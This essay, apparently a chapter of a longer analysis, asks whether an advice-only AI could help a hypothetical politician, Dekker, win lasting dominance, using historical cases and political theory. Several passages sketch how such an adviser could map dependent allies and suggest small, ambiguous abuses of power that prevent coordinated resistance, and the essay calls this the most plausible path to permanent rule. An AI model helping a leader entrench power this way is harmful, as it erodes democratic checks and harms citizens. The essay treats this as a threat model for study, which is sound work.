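But seven separate advisers might not help the rivals combine. If a party is sure that the other six will refuse Dekker's offers, the best advice for that party alone is to accept, and if three parties get and follow this advice, she wins. The rivals would do better to consult one adviser together and ask it how to punish the first party to defect.

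## What Bismarck, Talleyrand and the Medici achieved by skill

A few politicians outmaneuvered their rivals so thoroughly that people still study their methods. Otto von Bismarck united Germany after three wars in which no outside power intervened on his opponents' side. Charles Maurice de Talleyrand won defeated France a say in the peace settlement at Vienna. Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile and ran Florence for thirty years while rarely holding office. Given what these men achieved with human skill, Dekker's adviser might be able to achieve more.

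But all three also started with great resources. Bismarck had the Prussian army, Talleyrand represented a country of about 30 million people, and Cosimo belonged to one of the richest families in Florence. They also acted themselves, whereas Dekker's system only advises. The best clues to what their skill added come from times when the person left and the resources stayed, or the other way round.

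### Bismarck's three wars

When Bismarck became Prussia's chief minister in 1862, diplomats usually ranked Prussia last among Europe's five great powers. But its industry was growing fast and its army was undergoing major reforms.

Bismarck's first war, in 1864, was with Denmark, which had tried to bind the duchy of Schleswig more closely to itself despite its promises to Prussia and Austria. He presented himself as the defender of existing treaties, not of German nationalism. This made it easier for Austria to fight beside him and gave Britain and Russia less reason to intervene. Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and the neighbouring duchy of Holstein.

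A quarrel over the duchies then gave Bismarck his war with Austria. In October 1865 he met the French emperor, Napoleon III, who came to expect that France would gain from a long war between the two German powers. In April 1866 Bismarck signed an alliance with Italy, which would get Venetia if the allies won, so Austria had to fight on two fronts. Most of the larger German states still sided with Austria, but the Prussian army made up for this by winning the decisive battle at Königgrätz within three weeks. Bismarck then talked his king out of taking any Austrian land, which left Austria with less to avenge.

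In 1870 France objected when a relative of the Prussian king became a candidate for the Spanish throne. Bismarck received a telegram describing the king's conversation with the French ambassador, cut it so that it sounded like a snub, and published it. France declared war six days later. Because France looked like the aggressor, the south German states honoured their defensive alliances with Prussia. Bismarck also gave the London *Times* an old French proposal to take over Belgium, which alarmed the British. Austria waited to see who would win, and the Prussian army was soon winning.

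An AI that could only give advice could have suggested every one of these moves, including the cuts to the Ems telegram. But each plan ended in a battle and depended on an army winning it.

Some invented numbers show how military strength and diplomacy depended on each other. Suppose a strong army has a 75% chance of beating a lone opponent, but only a 30% chance if another power joins that opponent. For a weaker army, the chances are 40% and 10%. Excellent diplomacy cuts the risk of another power joining the opponent in each war from 50% to 10%.

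| | Ordinary diplomacy | Excellent diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong army wins all three wars | 14% | 35% |
| Weaker army wins all three wars | 2% | 5% |

Diplomacy more than doubles the chance of success in both rows, but with the weaker army the brilliant diplomat would still fail 19 times in 20.

Historians disagree about how much of this Bismarck planned. He wrote in old age that he had known a war with France must come before German unity. A. J. P. Taylor's 1955 biography instead portrayed him as an improviser who made good use of events. The crisis of 1870 fits Taylor's view fairly well. The candidate had withdrawn and the dispute was almost over when France demanded a promise that he would never stand again. Without that blunder, Bismarck would have had no telegram to edit. He was also lucky to survive being shot at by a student in Berlin in May 1866, a few weeks before the war with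 Austria.

### After Bismarck

Once Germany was united, Bismarck mainly wanted to stop France from finding an ally. He formed a league with the emperors of Russia and Austria-Hungary in 1873, an alliance with Austria-Hungary in 1879, and another with Austria-Hungary and Italy in 1882. In 1887 he added the secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia. Each side promised to stay neutral if the other fought a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary.

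The arrangement was hard to manage. In the Reinsurance Treaty, Germany promised to support Russia's aims in Bulgaria. In the same year, Bismarck encouraged Britain, Italy and Austria-Hungary to make agreements to hold Russia back in that region, and he expected them to succeed.

In March 1890 the new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck out. Russia wanted to renew its Reinsurance Treaty with Germany, but the next chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, and his advisers thought it clashed with Germany's other commitments and let it lapse. By 1894 Russia and France had an alliance, which Bismarck had worked for twenty years to prevent.

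Germany's army and industry had not weakened in those four years, so the change is some evidence that Bismarck's skill had been holding the system together. It isn't conclusive, because Bismarck himself had damaged relations with Russia in 1887 by stopping the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security, after which Russia borrowed in Paris. Germany's growing strength might also have led its neighbours to ally whoever was chancellor.

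An AI adviser might do better than Bismarck on this point, because it would not have to retire and could explain every awkward promise to Dekker's successor. But it could not make the successor listen, and it could not have saved Bismarck's job, which depended on the Kaiser's confidence.

### Talleyrand's two settlements

When Bismarck left office, others took over German policy with much the same resources. Talleyrand, by contrast, negotiated for France twice in little more than a year, during which the country's position changed completely.

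In May 1814, after Napoleon's first defeat, the victors gave France fairly gentle terms. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain planned to decide the rest of Europe's borders among themselves at the Congress of Vienna. When Talleyrand arrived that September, he objected to their calling themselves "allies", since the war was over, and spoke up for the smaller states they had shut out. According to Les Amis de Talleyrand, a society devoted to his memory, he told a Dutch delegate that France asked for absolutely nothing except a fair distribution of strength among the powers. Claiming to want nothing for France could make it easier for him to pass as a defender of principle.

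The victors' quarrel helped Talleyrand more. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony, while Austria and Britain opposed both. Meerts (2014), in *Diplomatic negotiation*, explains why the powers then let France into their inner circle. Austria needed a counterweight to Prussia, Britain wanted to keep both in check, and a fifth member could break a tie. On this account, Talleyrand showed the powers an interest they already had. France was in the same position as Dekker with her 31 seats when her two rivals hold 60 and 59.

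On 3 January 1815, France, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty promising to defend one another, with an army of 120,000 infantry and 30,000 cavalry. Britain, which had few soldiers to spare, could pay £20 a year for each infantryman it failed to send. None of the three meant to fight, and they let the news leak. Russia accepted a smaller Polish kingdom and Prussia settled for 40% of Saxony, so less than a year after its defeat, France had helped force two of the victors to back down.

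Later that month, Talleyrand wrote to his king that the coalition against France was dissolved. Five weeks later, Napoleon returned to France from exile on Elba, and the coalition re-formed at once. Napoleon tried to divide it by showing its members a copy of the secret treaty, but they were now more afraid of him than of one another.

After Waterloo, as Meerts notes, the powers excluded France from the talks on the second peace. The table compares the results.

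| | Treaty of May 1814 | Treaty of November 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| France's borders | Roughly those of 1792 | Roughly those of 1790 |
| Payment to the victors | None | 700 million francs |
| Foreign occupation | None | 150,000 troops for up to five years |

Talleyrand had failed to soften the demands and resigned in September, leaving his successor to sign. He was presumably as clever as he had been in January, but this time he had no division among the other powers that he could use.

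Some historians doubt that Talleyrand achieved much even at Vienna. Henry Kissinger, in *The Congress of Vienna* (1956), called the credit given to Talleyrand's negotiating skill a "legend". He argued that the effectiveness of diplomacy depends partly on the relative strength of states and how they are organised at home. He suggested that the legend grew out of Talleyrand's long reports to his king, who had stayed in Paris, because Talleyrand's shaky position at home gave him a motive to seem indispensable. *Revue Politique* also rejects the claim that Talleyrand rebuilt Europe, and says that Napoleon's return wiped out whatever influence Talleyrand had gained.

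The terms of 1815 support Kissinger on the main point. Still, someone had to notice that Austria and Britain might sign a treaty with France, which they had just defeated, and propose it before the quarrel ended. A less perceptive envoy might have missed the chance. Dekker's adviser would be valuable for spotting such chances, but only when her rivals had fallen out.

### How the Medici party worked

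Cosimo's case comes closest to Dekker's because he competed against other leading families in one city, under rules that made it hard for anyone to stay in charge. Florence filled its highest offices every two months by drawing names from bags.

In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) used records of marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 elite families to study how Cosimo de' Medici won power in Florence. His party and its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, were about equally wealthy. In 1427 the typical family in the Medici party had 20,874 florins, and the typical oligarch family had 21,053. Both parties included old and newer families, although the oligarchs had few of the newest.

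The difference lay in who had ties to whom. The table compares the Medici with four of the most prestigious families on the other side.

| | Medici | Four leading rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages within the family's own quarter of the city | 14% | 36% |
| Business ties within its own quarter | 59% | 31% |
| Other elite families that a typical marriage partner had married into | 2 | 4.5 |

The Medici married into old families from other parts of Florence and did business with newly risen families nearby. These two groups of followers looked down on each other, lived apart and rarely met. Most could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici, so they could not easily unite against the family. The oligarchs had married one another so often that several families had an equal claim to lead.

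This mattered in September 1434, a year after the oligarchs had exiled Cosimo. Their leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some came, and after looking around and talking it over, they began to drift away. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly to defend the city hall, though Cosimo was in Venice. The government recalled him and banished his enemies.

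Cosimo's manner suited his position. He rarely spoke in public, and he usually ended meetings with petitioners by promising to look into the matter. When an ally asked him to speak more clearly, he is supposed to have answered, "Learn my language!" Padgett and Ansell call his style *robust action*, meaning moves that people can interpret in different ways and that keep one's options open. The new families saw him as their champion, while his in-laws from the old families assumed he was only using the new ones.

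### Whether Cosimo had a plan

Machiavelli, writing almost a century later, credited the Medici with deep and ruthless schemes. Padgett and Ansell disagree, writing that Cosimo "did not design his centralized party" and did not intend to take over the state until very late.

In their account, his enemies created the party for him. Wool workers had seized power in 1378, and when the old elite recovered control, it refused to marry into families that had sided with the revolt. In 1394 the government even banished a respected moderate for life for urging a man to go through with a marriage into one of the outcast families. The outcasts had few people left to marry except one another and the Medici, who had kept ties to both sides.

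Wars between 1424 and 1433 then brought ruinous taxes, and newer families looked for a powerful neighbour to protect them. The oligarchs had agreed to keep these families down, so the Medici were the only great family free to help. Of the new families with business ties to the Medici, 90% became active supporters.

Padgett and Ansell make a good case that nobody could have planned the whole sequence, since it began before Cosimo was born. Their claim about his intentions is harder to test, because a man who hid his aims from his own allies would not have left a written plan, and they concede that nobody knows how much he intended. The party may also have revolved around the Medici less completely than it appears in the sources. The historian Dale Kent, whose lists Padgett and Ansell use, identified its members mainly from letters to and from the family, so she was less likely to find supporters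 who dealt only with one another.

Luck played a clear part in Cosimo de' Medici's return from exile, because the draw for office in 1434 happened to produce a council full of his friends. Suppose each draw had a one-in-six chance of doing so. With six draws a year, an exile whose party stayed loyal would have about a 67% chance of at least one friendly council within twelve months. Cosimo was lucky that the right names came up so soon, but his party had to hold together until they did.

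No one in Florence, not even Cosimo, could see the whole network that Padgett and Ansell later mapped. Dekker's adviser could draw a similar map of her parliament from voting records, joint bills and old friendships, and show her which members had only one route to power. She might become that route for a few of them. Making dozens depend on her would take years, and it would also require rivals as determined to shut those members out as the oligarchs were.

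### What the bank did

The Medici had 199,672 florins in 1427, about sixteen times as much as the typical family in the political elite. Of the families in the network, only the Strozzi had more, and they lost to the Medici. The Alberti had been the pope's bankers before the Medici, but their enemies still banished them. The Medici bank was of little use for recruiting supporters, because many of its partners and employees came from families that opposed the Medici.

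These comparisons make it unlikely that money alone put Cosimo in power, but he would have struggled without it. During the wars he lent the city large sums, which made him look like its saviour and may have earned him a profit. Before his enemies moved against him in 1433, he shifted much of his wealth out of their reach and used some of it to win friends in Venice, whereas Dekker has no such reserve to live on if she loses.

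The Medici were not always subtle. In 1458, Cosimo's allies staged a coup to tighten their hold on the government. Cosimo died in 1464, and his family remained in charge for another thirty years. In 1494, a French army invaded Italy, and Cosimo's great-grandson Piero handed over Florence's fortresses without the city's consent. The Florentines drove him out, and the bank collapsed the same year.

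The family returned in 1512 because Spanish troops sacked nearby Prato and frightened Florence into taking them back. It's hard to say what this proves about skill, because Piero was a poor politician but also had a weaker bank than Cosimo and faced a French army. Still, the family had dominated the city for sixty years, which suggests that a well-placed party can outlast its founder.

### Talented people who failed

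Bismarck, Talleyrand and Cosimo are famous because they succeeded, so we can't infer from their careers how often such talent succeeds. If a hundred equally gifted politicians attempted something as ambitious and five managed it, anyone who read only those five biographies would think skill nearly always works. Baumgartner and colleagues chose their sample of lobbying issues without regard to who succeeded. Nobody has a similar sample of gifted politicians, but historians have recorded some who failed.

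Joseph von Radowitz, a close adviser to an earlier Prussian king, tried to unite Germany under Prussia in 1849 and 1850, mainly by negotiation. He persuaded most of the smaller states to join, but Prussia gave up the plan after Austria, with Russia's support, threatened war. By 1866 Austria and Russia had fallen out over the Crimean War, and Prussia had a much better army. Radowitz may have been less able than Bismarck, but he also faced an opponent with a powerful backer, which Bismarck never did. Bismarck kept Russia friendly with some skill, but he did not cause the Crimean War.

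France had another capable negotiator in Armand de Caulaincourt, who met the allies in February 1814 and urged Napoleon to make peace while he still could. Napoleon kept hoping for a victory and lost his throne within weeks. In Florence, Machiavelli served the republic for fourteen years and knew a great deal about power, but the Medici dismissed him when they returned in 1512. He wrote *The Prince*, his guide to winning and keeping power, after his dismissal.

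These examples are as hand-picked as the successes, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them either. Radowitz and Caulaincourt both had reasonable plans, but Radowitz lost to a stronger coalition and Caulaincourt couldn't persuade a stubborn employer. Better advice would have helped Radowitz only by telling him to wait, and Caulaincourt's advice was already good.

### An adviser without an office

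Edward House, a rich Texan, came closer to doing the job of Dekker's adviser than any of these men. He became Woodrow Wilson's confidant a year before Wilson won the American presidency in 1912. House turned down a place in the cabinet and held no formal post until October 1918, yet ministers and ambassadors sought him out because they knew the president listened to him.

It is hard to tell how much Wilson gained from this. He won in 1912 with only 42% of the vote, because the Republicans had split between two candidates. Historians also rely heavily on House's diary, and House, like Talleyrand in his reports, had good reason to make himself look important.

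House acted as Wilson's delegate as well as his adviser. Wilson sent him to Europe to explore peace terms during the First World War, and in early 1919 left him to carry on the negotiations in Paris while Wilson went home for a month. Wilson returned convinced that House had conceded too much. Whether or not this was fair, House lost the president's trust after acting as a delegate, and the two men never met again after June 1919.

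In November 1919 the Senate was blocking the peace treaty, and House wrote to Wilson suggesting a way to get it through. Wilson had suffered a severe stroke, and his wife controlled what reached him. House received no answer, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

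## Whether political dominance can last without force

Edward House lost his influence when one man stopped trusting him. Any position that rests only on goodwill can be lost the same way. For Dekker to become irremovable without force, something other than goodwill has to keep people following her after they stop wanting to.

### The unarmed prophet

Girolamo Savonarola, a friar, became the most influential man in Florence after the city drove out the Medici in 1494. He held no office and commanded no soldiers, but his sermons helped shape the new republic, and in February 1497 his followers publicly burned mirrors, playing cards and works of art. The pope excommunicated him that May. In April 1498 a trial by fire meant to show that God was on his side was called off. A crowd stormed his convent the next day, and the government executed him in May.

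Machiavelli, who lived in Florence at the time, drew a general rule from this in *The Prince* (reproduced in the online Medieval Sourcebook). He held that armed prophets have always won and unarmed ones have come to ruin, because people are easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded. He concluded that a leader must be able to compel people once they stop believing.

Machiavelli's evidence that unarmed leaders fall is thin. He contrasted Savonarola with Moses, Cyrus, Theseus and Romulus, but at least two of these are legends, and people remember all four because they succeeded. Christianity counts against his view, since it spread for about three centuries without an army. But the Romans executed its founder, so it is weak evidence that an unarmed leader can personally stay in charge.

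In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. By this definition, if Dekker dominated her country without controlling its police and army, her dominance would amount to influence over whoever did control them. But Weber did not think states normally rule by force. He thought rulers also need people to accept their authority, whether because of tradition, law or *charisma* (personal devotion to a leader), and a staff whose loyalty they secure with pay and honour. When Savonarola's charisma failed, he had little else to rely on.

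### Why force needs obedience

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many, given that the many are always stronger. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Force can't be the ultimate basis of government if a ruler first has to win over the people who use it.

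In *On Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence, which people often confuse. *Power*, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, so it belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. *Violence* depends on tools such as guns. A government always has better weapons than its opponents, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. During the French protests of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals, and Arendt thought he won their support with concessions because commands would not have been enough.

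Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, turned this idea into a strategy. His *From Dictatorship to Democracy* lists what rulers need: authority, people to work for them, skills, habits of belief, material resources and the ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. Sharp notes that the military dictators of El Salvador and Guatemala each fell in about two weeks in 1944, and the communist governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia within weeks in 1989. But he chose these cases because they were fast, and he says the same struggle took ten years in Poland.

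Arendt conceded that violence can always destroy power, though it can't create it. She thought that Gandhi's methods, which worked against Britain, would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), Brian Martin objected that Sharp divides society too neatly into rulers and subjects, since nearly everybody in a bureaucracy, for example, has both superiors and subordinates. Martin thought the theory worked best when there was an obvious oppressor.

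That objection matters for Dekker, who would not look like a dictator. If she dominated parliament through many favours and sensible compromises, her colleagues might all feel that she had too much influence without knowing what to stop doing.

Machiavelli and Hume disagree less than they seem to. A leader needs followers who still obey when the public has lost faith, as Machiavelli argued, but those followers must themselves be willing, as Hume argued. A few hundred loyal guards might have saved Savonarola after thousands of his admirers abandoned him. Anyone who wants to rule a country must therefore persuade some people much more firmly than others, and an adviser could help identify those people.

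### Obeying because others obey

Hume also noticed that a tyrant's own physical strength gives him little power. The rest of his power depends on what each person thinks, or on what each supposes others think, so a whole country can obey a ruler nobody wants.

Suppose an official dislikes the ruler and receives an order she would rather refuse. If she refuses and enough colleagues do the same, the ruler falls and she gains 4 points. If too few join her, she loses 6. She should refuse only if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%. When all officials expect the others to obey, they all obey, which proves them right. If they all started to expect the others to refuse, the ruler would fall immediately, even though nobody's opinion of him had changed.

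*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) applies this reasoning to limits on government. Citizens can punish a ruler who violates their rights only if they act together, and they disagree about what counts as a violation. Where they agree, the limits are self-enforcing because officials do better by respecting them.

Collapse can be sudden and very hard to predict. Suppose one of ten army commanders will refuse an order to fire on a crowd whatever the others do, another will refuse once one has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will end up refusing. But if the second commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two refusals, only the first will refuse, and the ruler will survive. An outside observer would see a revolution in the first case and a single mutineer in the second, even though the two armies were almost identical.

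An adviser that knew how cautious each commander was could tell a ruler whom to promote. But commanders have good reason to hide how cautious they are, and some may not know until they face a crowd.

This mechanism is Dekker's best hope of staying dominant without force. If everyone in her parliament expects everyone else to follow her, nobody gains by being the first to stop. But a single public failure can change everyone's expectations at once, as happened to Savonarola after the trial by fire.

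### The pope and the king

The medieval popes came closer than almost anyone to commanding kings by words. In 1076 the German king Henry IV and many of his bishops called on Pope Gregory VII to step down. Gregory excommunicated Henry and released his subjects from their oaths to him. Gregory had no army that could reach Germany, but the German princes told Henry they would abandon him unless he got the excommunication lifted within a year. In January 1077 Henry crossed the Alps and spent three days as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa, in northern Italy, before Gregory absolved him.

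Many of the princes already wanted to be rid of Henry, and some had recently fought him. The excommunication gave them a respectable reason to desert him and a deadline they all knew about. It raised each prince's confidence that others would desert too, much as a signal would in Weingast's model.

Gregory excommunicated Henry again in 1080 and recognised a rival king, Rudolf, whom some of the princes had elected. This time far fewer people deserted Henry. Rudolf died after a battle that autumn, and Henry chose a pope of his own and invaded Italy. He took Rome in 1084, and his pope crowned him emperor while Gregory sheltered in a fortress. A Norman ally rescued Gregory, but the Norman army sacked the city. The Romans were so angry that Gregory had to leave with his rescuers, and he died in exile the following year.

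Gregory used the same penalty both times, so the difference in outcome lay mostly in what other people were ready to do. He also depended on other people's soldiers in both cases. In 1077 the threat came from the princes, and in 1084 he needed help from the Normans and lost Rome as a result.

Later popes continued Gregory's dispute with Henry, and in 1122 Henry's son gave up the right to invest bishops with the ring and staff that symbolised their spiritual office. People's belief in the papacy survived Gregory's defeat because it did not depend on any one pope. Dekker could likewise build up an institution, such as a respected party or a budget office that everyone trusts, but somebody else would eventually run it.

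### Rank without enforcement

*The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, distinguishes two ways of gaining rank: *dominance*, in which others defer to a person out of fear, and *prestige*, in which others admire a person's skill and defer voluntarily in return for the chance to stay close and learn.

If people defer to someone in return for a benefit, they should continue only as long as they receive it. Dekker's colleagues may defer to her for years because her vote counts are always right. Once they learn that the counts come from an AI system, they may get one of their own and have less reason to defer to her. Hume also doubted that admiration alone gives a person much influence. He thought that a wise and virtuous person without public office would have little influence beyond a narrow circle.

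Experiments support the distinction but have tested it mainly over short periods. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Joey Cheng and colleagues had small groups of students solve a problem together and found that both the admired and the feared members gained influence. This suggests that people can gain rank through prestige, without threats. A brief exercise among strangers can't show whether the admired members would still have had that influence a year later.

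In *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites*, Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020) studied whether people keep high rank when nobody can enforce it. They put 378 people into groups of six and gave each member a rank by lottery. In every round, members met in pairs, and each chose to claim a prize or concede it. If only one claimed, that member got 10 points and the other got 1. If both made the same choice, they got nothing. Each pair saw a recommendation that the higher-ranked member claim, but nobody had to comply.

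In some groups, members could also overthrow the ranking. If all three pairs failed to agree in the same round, the computer drew new ranks. When members couldn't share their winnings, every group with this option used it at least once, and the average was about 11 times in 50 rounds. The average fell to about three when members could share, but the original ranking still lasted to the end in only one of 15 groups.

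Groups became stable when an overthrow happened to put already generous people at the top. The risk of losing their position did not make high-ranking members more generous. The generous leaders kept their rank and earned more than the leaders of unstable groups, so an adviser could have helped greedy leaders by telling them to share.

The experiment is a harsh test, because a lottery gives nobody a reason to admire the winners, and the top rank's advantage was very large. A leader with ability would probably last longer. But the results are evidence against the idea that people will respect a ranking just because it helps them coordinate.

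### Long rule that losers accept

Some parties have dominated democracies for decades while their opponents were free to organise. Sweden's Social Democrats led the government from 1932 to 1976, except for a few months in 1936, and Tage Erlander was prime minister for 23 of those years. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993. A party can therefore keep winning for a very long time by mostly social means, without needing to suppress the opposition. But both parties could still be removed, and they left office after losing elections in 1976 and 1993 respectively.

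In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski offers an explanation for why opponents of a dominant party put up with losing for so long. Suppose two parties toss a coin to decide who governs, and toss it again at the end of each term. The loser would do better today by rebelling, but may still accept defeat if the chance of winning later is good enough. The winner may agree to another toss because refusing would provoke a fight. The rules then hold without anybody above the parties to enforce them.

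Invented numbers can illustrate what happens when one side wins too often. Suppose a term in government is worth 100 points, which the parties divide, and each future term counts for 80% as much as the one before it. If the losing party rebels, it has an even chance of taking all 100 points in every term from now on, which is worth 500 points in total, but it loses 50 points in the fight, win or lose. Rebellion is therefore worth 200 points on average (half of 500, minus 50).

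| Dekker's chance of winning each election | Her share while in office | What accepting defeat is worth to her rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 230 |
| 90% | 70 | 166 |
| 90% | 55 | 229 |

In the middle row, Dekker's rival does better by fighting. An adviser that made Dekker almost unbeatable would remove her rival's main reason for obeying the rules that put her in office. She can restore that reason by taking much less while she governs.

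The historical record is roughly consistent with this. Przeworski reported that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and most stable when the head of government changed about every two to five years. These are correlations, and a country already in trouble may produce lopsided legislatures. According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), a country's first peaceful change of government through an election is rare, but later ones are more likely.

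### Borrowing the state's force

Savonarola never had coercive power, but Dekker could acquire a great deal of it by winning an election. A prime minister who has never held a weapon can have the police clear a square, because they are legally required to obey her. Przeworski calls it a miracle of democracy that "people who have guns obey those without them".

This weakens the argument that advice can't lead to lasting dominance because advice isn't force. Dekker needs only social skill to get the job, and the job gives her the power to use force. Jailing her rivals would no longer count as winning by social means, but it would harm them just as much.

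People have borrowed force in this way for a long time. Machiavelli describes how Pope Alexander VI dissolved the marriage of Louis XII of France and received French soldiers to help his son, Cesare Borgia, conquer part of central Italy. But Louis kept control, and when Borgia attacked Tuscany, the king made him stop. Borgia tried to build up forces of his own, but after his father died in 1503, he lost most of what he had won. Machiavelli thought that rulers who rise through someone else's favour find it easy to gain power but hard to keep it.

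A modern head of government may be harder to remove, because the office brings influence over the people who could take it away. In January 1933 the German president, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Hitler's party held only a third of the seats in parliament, and conservative politicians had persuaded Hindenburg that they could control him. Within a month, after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg used his emergency powers under Article 48 of the constitution to suspend basic civil liberties by decree.

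Hitler also had hundreds of thousands of storm troopers, so he did not succeed by social means alone. But his attempt to seize power by force in 1923 failed, and he gained control of the police ten years later by being appointed chancellor.

### What can stop a leader from keeping it

Term limits are the simplest protection. Przeworski found that presidents who could and did run again won about two times out of three, and that most presidents who left office did so because of term limits. At that rate, a president would have about a 13% chance of winning five re-elections in a row. An adviser might raise the chance of winning each one from 67% to 90%, which would raise the chance of winning all five to 59%. A strict limit would still prevent the president from running again after the last permitted term. Dekker's country, like most parliamentary systems, probably has no such limit for prime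 ministers. Where a limit exists, a leader can try to change it or govern through a loyal successor.

Courts can rule that a leader has broken the law, but they have no army to enforce the ruling. Their strength comes partly from telling everyone the same thing at the same time. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation from violators if some institution states clearly what counts as a violation. A court can't fill this role if nobody listens to it. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* (2010), examine how a court can make a constitution more stable by deferring to public opinion.

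A leader may even want a court that can remove her. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models leaders who promise to reward their supporters and are later tempted to break that promise. Supporters foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can judge will struggle to recruit them. If she organises her supporters into a court that could remove her, they have reason to believe her promises, and she can recruit more. Dekker could do something similar by letting her party's members of parliament dismiss her at any time. By Myerson's reasoning, an adviser that wanted her to have as many committed supporters as possible might tell her to make herself easier to remove.

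It is harder for one politician to gain control of the police and the army at once when different offices command them. If regional governments run the police and the president appoints the generals, Dekker has to win several contests before she controls both. Germany had this protection until July 1932, when the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 of the constitution to take over the government of Prussia, the largest state, along with its police. Hitler's government inherited that control six months later.

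Political dominance ultimately depends on whether officials obey. In December 2024 the elected president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Some of the soldiers were visibly reluctant. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Winning an election had given Yoon temporary, lawful command of the army, but he could not make it do whatever he wanted. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from depending on the obedience of others, and Forethought sees the same danger in machines loyal to one person.

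Yoon's attempt was easy to recognise as an abuse of power. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, explains why a more careful leader might succeed. People resist an abuse only if they expect others to resist as well, and they can't expect that if they aren't sure others see an abuse. A leader can therefore take steps that are too small or too ambiguous to make everyone resist at once.

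Suppose Prime Minister Dekker postpones a local election by six weeks because of a flood. Half the country finds this sensible, and the other half thinks she is afraid of losing. The protesters conclude that their neighbours don't care about democracy, and the people who stay at home conclude that the protesters would object to anything she did. Even if the postponement was legal, each side now expects less help from the other, so both are less likely to resist when she does something worse.

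Finding such steps takes legal knowledge, good timing and an accurate picture of public opinion, and an advice-only AI could supply all three. Dekker would only have to sign the orders. This seems the most plausible way that advice might lead to permanent rule, though it ends in control of the state's force.

Political dominance without force doesn't always last. In an interview in ECPS's *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski says that leaders who try to undermine democracy without abolishing elections often fail, and points to Poland and Brazil as countries where elections reversed the process. Fixed election dates may help, because everyone notices when a promised election doesn't take place, whereas people can disagree for months about whether Dekker's appointments to the electoral commission were fair.
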